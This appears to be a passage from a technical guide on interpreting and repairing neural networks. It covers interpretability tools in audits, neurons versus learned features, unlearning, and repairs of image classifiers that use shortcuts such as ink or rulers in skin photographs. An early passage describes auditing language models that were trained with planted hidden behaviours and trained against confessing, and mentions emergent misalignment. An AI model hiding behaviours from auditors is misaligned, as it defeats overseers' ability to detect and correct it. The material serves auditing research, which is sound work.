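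Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an internal tool can add. Let *D* be the decisions the investigator has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. For the best possible investigator,

gain in accuracy from *W* ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The term *I* is the information that the tool's output gives about the new decision beyond what the investigator already knows. If *I* is 0.005 nats, the gain can't exceed √0.0025 = 0.05, or five percentage points. If the investigator already knows the whole rule from the model's explanation, *I* is zero and no tool can help.

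*Pando*'s models have only two billion parameters, and real models rarely follow a rule with four conditions. The autoencoders had also been made for the general model, so they may have had no features for the rules that the researchers added later. Still, more realistic audits don't clearly favour internal tools either. Across AuditBench, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those with the stronger training, the tools lowered average success by more than three points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also reports that AI investigators get no clear gains from activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

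All these tests use planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that a tool's measured benefit can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, and that it's unclear whether the benefit carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. Emergent misalignment is closer to a natural fault, because nobody trained the models to suggest robbing banks. Simple questions revealed that fault, and features then helped to explain it and gave an earlier warning. An engineer should probably start with prompting, because it takes little effort and is often enough, and use internal tools when the model's answers look normal or when two explanations predict the same answers.

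### Neurons or learned features

An engineer who looks inside a model has to choose which units to study, such as neurons or learned features. Marks and colleagues needed learned features because they could interpret almost none of Pythia's neurons. On a grammar task, fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Results like these led many researchers to train sparse autoencoders before trying to explain a model.

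Several studies from 2026 reopen the question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Their neurons were the hidden units of the model's MLP layers, one of the two main types of layer in a language model. Marks and colleagues had counted any single coordinate of the activations as a neuron, and this broader definition may explain part of the difference in results.

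In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) reported work at Anthropic on three common objections to using neurons to interpret models: that one neuron responds to many unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

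A single neuron can still have several uses. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is easy to understand, but an engineer who switched it off to make the model less useful to hackers might also damage the model's knowledge of the Bible. Facts are also still spread across neurons, so making the model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those involved represent something related to the fact.

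Researchers at the company Goodfire reached similar conclusions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons are sparse, behave predictably and fit short descriptions. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, and argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that nearly 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B, a large open model, have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still appear to be mixed.

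Neurons are parts of the model itself, so an engineer who uses them for repair doesn't have to train an autoencoder or worry about what it leaves out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods and help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so an engineer who already has labels should try a simple classifier first.

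Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine models after unlearning, a repair meant to delete hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

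## Checking that a repair holds

An image classifier can keep its fault after a repair, much as a language model can keep knowledge that unlearning has only hidden. If either ink or a ruler beside a mole is enough to make a classifier output "melanoma", a repair that removes only its response to ink will still leave it mislabelling a harmless mole with both beside it. Further training can strengthen its response to the ruler, since relying on the ruler may now be the easiest way to fit the training data.

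A correction can also come too late in the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran images through classifiers with and without a visual cue, such as a background. In the run with the cue, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the other run, one layer at a time. If the cue raises a score from 5 to 8 and the replacement lowers it to 5.6, it has removed 2.4 of the 3 points, or 80% of the effect. Deeper in the network, traces of the cue spread beyond its original location, and in still later layers the replacement stopped working. These results don't rule out projection, which can act on a whole layer, but a repair limited to the artefact's location may have to act early in the network.

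### Suppressing one shortcut can make another worse

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. Each picture shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

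The researchers tested general changes to the training images, changes aimed at one shortcut, methods that use shortcut labels, and methods that guess those labels. The table shows some of the results. Its last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the background, the object or both don't match the car.

| Training | Accuracy on the usual mix | Background | Object | Both |
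|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced by object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Balancing the data by object removed the object shortcut but made the drop for unusual backgrounds 3.9 times as large. Balancing it by both object and background worked, but lowered performance on the usual mix by 26 points.

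Of the ten methods that used no shortcut labels, seven made at least one shortcut worse, three of them by less than a point. Some methods guess the labels from a network's early mistakes, but the network learned the background first and the object slightly later, so the guesses mostly reflected whichever shortcut was dominant at the time.

Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and another classifier that sets the weight of each layer. It did well on both shortcuts, but the engineer has to know what the shortcuts are.

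The researchers also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to the test images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The evidence that repairs made this shortcut worse is weaker than for UrbanCars. For example, after training against the texture shortcut, the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons rose from 30 to 36 percentage points, but this increase amounts to only three of the class's 50 test images.

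### An invented example with two shortcuts

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a linear model in which the contributions of valid features and shortcuts add up. The following classifier and its 1,000 test images are invented. The lesion contributes +1 to the score if it is a melanoma and −1 if it is a mole. Ink contributes +4 if present and −4 if absent, and a ruler contributes +2 if present and −2 if absent. The classifier predicts melanoma if the total is positive. The repair removes only ink's contribution.

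| Images | Number | Score before | Score after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moles, neither artefact | 720 | −7 | −3 | Still right |
| Moles, ink only | 110 | +1 | −3 | Now right |
| Moles, ruler only | 50 | −3 | +1 | Now wrong |
| Moles, both | 20 | +5 | +1 | Still wrong |
| Melanomas, neither artefact | 10 | −5 | −1 | Still wrong |
| Melanomas, ink only | 10 | +3 | −1 | Now wrong |
| Melanomas, ruler only | 20 | −1 | +3 | Now right |
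| Melanomas, both | 60 | +7 | +3 | Still right |

Average accuracy rises from 84% to 91%, but accuracy on moles pictured with a ruler but no ink falls from 100% to 0%. The absence of ink used to outweigh the ruler in the model's predictions on these images, but ink no longer affects them.

Several checks would miss this. Adding ink no longer changes any score, so the repair looks perfect. Accuracy on images without artefacts stays at 720 out of 730. The accuracy of the worst subgroup doesn't change either, because it was 0% before the repair and still is. Comparing each subgroup before and after the repair reveals the problem, if someone has labelled the rulers.

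Adding a ruler to the 720 plain moles also reveals it, because all of them become false alarms. Before the repair, the same test would have changed no labels, although the ruler raised every score by 4 points both times. An engineer should therefore measure changes in the score as well as changed labels. Alavi found the same problem in a network with eight planted shortcuts. A test that counted changed labels detected none of them in three of five training runs, while a test based on the score detected all eight.

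The effect also occurs in real photographs. Alavi trained a network on bird photographs containing two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the network's reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing its reliance on both shortcuts raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%.

In the invented example, the network gives the ruler exactly as much weight after the repair as before. A larger drop in accuracy, like those in UrbanCars, doesn't by itself show that a network relies more on the second shortcut, because the drop may be larger only because the first shortcut no longer helps it.

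### What later methods achieved

*MiMu* (2025) aims to reduce the influence of several shortcuts in transformers, not to eliminate it, and does not establish how the shortcuts interact. Alavi's method, PEEL, edits suspected shortcuts in an image, measures how much each edit changes the score, checks a sample of the edits and retrains the network on the edited images.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group. Waterbirds shows birds on land or water backgrounds, and Spawrious shows dogs whose usual backgrounds change between training and testing.

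| Method | UrbanCars | Waterbirds | Spawrious, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 20.0% | 74.1% | 34.1% |
| ShortcutProbe (2025) | 88.5% | 85.6% | 32.7% |
| Last layer retrained with shortcut labels | 86.9% | 92.2% | 44.1% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 94.1% | 94.0% | – |
| PEEL variant, generated edits | 72.0% | 80.0% | 46.5% |

These are large improvements on UrbanCars, but the best result depends on exact edits, which are possible only because the pictures consist of separate layers. With ordinary photographs, an engineer would need an image generator, and only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic check changed the type of background. Edits that damage the object can also reduce accuracy. When Alavi covered only the background shortcut in the bird photographs and let 5% of the edits swap the bird without changing its label, accuracy on the worst group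 fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### Seven artefacts in skin images

Medical images can have many more than two shortcuts. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, labelled seven artefacts by hand in 3,466 images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. None correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A network might combine several weak correlations, but the researchers thought the bias more likely came mainly from differences people can't see, such as those between cameras.

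To measure the shortcuts, they built "trap sets", in which the artefacts pointed to one diagnosis in training and the opposite one in testing. They then applied Learning Not to Learn, which trains a small classifier to detect each artefact from the network's activations, while changing the network to make detection harder.

For a ResNet18, the AUC on the trap test rose from 44.7% to 51.4%, which is still about as good as guessing. On a separate teaching collection, it rose from 72.2% to 76.0% for dermoscopic images and from 65.8% to 68.2% for ordinary photographs. The paper emphasises a larger gain on the photographs, from 63.4% to 70.1%, but those figures come from two different network designs, so the gain may not be due to the method.

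Bissoto and colleagues concluded that current debiasing methods were not ready to solve the problem of bias in skin-lesion models. They had tested only one method, though it was among the best at the time. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) adds that Bissoto and colleagues never tested the seven artefact classifiers separately, so nobody can tell which helped. Pahde and colleagues' later repairs worked better against single planted artefacts, which are easier to correct than seven at once.

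### Six checks in order

The checks below go from known faults to unknown ones. Each check should use images that the repair did not use.

1. **Accuracy on each subgroup.** Split the test images by class and by every combination of known artefacts, and compare the results with those from before the repair. This can't reveal an artefact without labels, and rare combinations need extra images. In UrbanCars, both shortcuts are misleading in only one training picture in 400.
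2. **Response to the inserted artefact.** Add each known artefact to images of every class and record the change in score. Divide the change by the spread of the network's scores, as for Rahman and colleagues' controls, in case the repair has shrunk all the scores. A pasted ruler may also differ from the rulers in real photographs, so a weak response to it isn't conclusive.
3. **Accuracy on clean data.** This shows whether the repair damaged valid features. In tests described in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), augmentation reduced reliance on a planted shortcut but lowered accuracy both with and without it. Good clean accuracy doesn't show that the shortcut has gone.
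4. **A fresh search for sufficient explanations.** Run the search on the repaired network and have an expert read any new results. It can reveal a shortcut that the old one had masked, but it may miss tints and other changes that affect the whole image.
5. **New failing inputs from a different method.** If the repair used concept vectors, for example, generate patches or edit whole images. Compare each edit with a placebo of the same kind, such as replacing one forest with another. In Alavi's tests, comparisons with simple changes such as crops wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, while comparisons with proper placebos confirmed none. Finding no failures may only mean that the generator can't draw the relevant feature.
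6. **Data from another source.** Images from a different clinic and camera can expose shortcuts that nobody has named. They won't expose one that both sources share, and a drop in accuracy may have other causes. Bissoto and colleagues' second collection, for instance, contains deliberately difficult teaching cases.

The first three checks mostly cover faults the engineer already knows about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same criticism of the usual tests, which confirm that a network avoids known shortcuts but not that it uses meaningful features.

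The original data alone can't show which features are meaningful. Alavi proves this for one valid feature and one shortcut by swapping their roles without changing the training data. On images where the two features disagree, a classifier that is right 90% of the time before the swap is right only 10% of the time after it. Determining which feature is valid therefore requires an expert or new evidence.

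### When the repair optimised the explanation

A clean heat map is weak evidence that a repair worked if the repair trained the network to produce it. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) tested this in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, using images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The table shows accuracy on the test images and the share of the square that each type of heat map highlighted.

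| Repair | Accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Reward for using the digit | 96.6% | 21.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Each penalty worked best on the heat map it targeted. An engineer who penalised input gradients and checked only those would see a perfect score, even though LIME still highlighted a third of the square. Penalising both input gradients and Grad-CAM lowered their scores to 0.0% and 3.1%, but LIME's score was still 29.6%.

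The network repaired with the penalty on input gradients scored 98.8%, the same as a network trained without any squares. This suggests that at least this repair stopped the network relying on the square, although Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the repaired networks still did. Some of the remaining highlighting probably marks squares the networks didn't use, just as heat maps highlighted hospital tags in networks that didn't use them. In the last row, accuracy rose by almost 18 points even though the Grad-CAM map got worse.

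The engineer should check the repair with an explanation method that the repair didn't optimise, and run the same method on a control classifier that doesn't use the shortcut.

### When to stop, retrain or restrict use

The evidence above suggests the following rule, for which the engineer sets a minimum accuracy for each subgroup and a limit on the response to each artefact before the repair:

- **Stop** when every subgroup meets its minimum, no known artefact moves the score more than its limit, and neither a new method nor a new source reveals another serious fault.
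- **Retrain from new data** when the training set has too few counterexamples, or when two rounds of repair have only moved the errors from one subgroup to another.
- **Restrict the network's use** when it still fails after that, or when new data aren't available.

In Alavi's linear model, a repair doesn't always have to remove every shortcut. The valid features only need to outweigh all the remaining shortcuts combined. In the invented example, the lesion counts for 1 and the ruler for 2, so the engineer can't stop after removing ink. If the lesion counted for 3, the ruler could no longer change an answer by itself.

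Retraining only the last layer can help to show how much retraining a repair needs. In Alavi's bird classifier, which started from a network trained on ImageNet, this raised accuracy on the worst group to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. In a network trained from scratch on cats and dogs with four shortcuts, retraining the last layer brought worst-group accuracy to only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% from retraining the whole network. That network had never properly learned to recognise the animals, so its earlier layers provided few useful features for a new last layer.

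An engineer can also estimate the error that remains. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, Alavi proves that

error on edited images ≤ error on ordinary images + *c* / (1 − *b*)

where *c* is the share of predictions that an edit changes and *b* is the largest plausible share of bad edits. With several types of edit, the one with the largest value of *c* / (1 − *b*) counts. If the ordinary error is 5%, *c* is 6% and *b* is 10%, the limit is 5% + 6.7% = 11.7%. The edits that pass the check must be a fair sample, and the limit covers only one tested edit at a time. It says nothing about an untested artefact, or about ink and a ruler together.

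Restricting a network's use works best when someone can recognise the dangerous condition before it gives an answer. For example, a clinic can retake a photograph that shows a ruler, or send the patient straight to a dermatologist. If the network fails on another clinic's images and nobody knows why, only the clinics where it passed should use it, and they should check regularly for new cameras or procedures. If it fails there too, they should stop using it.
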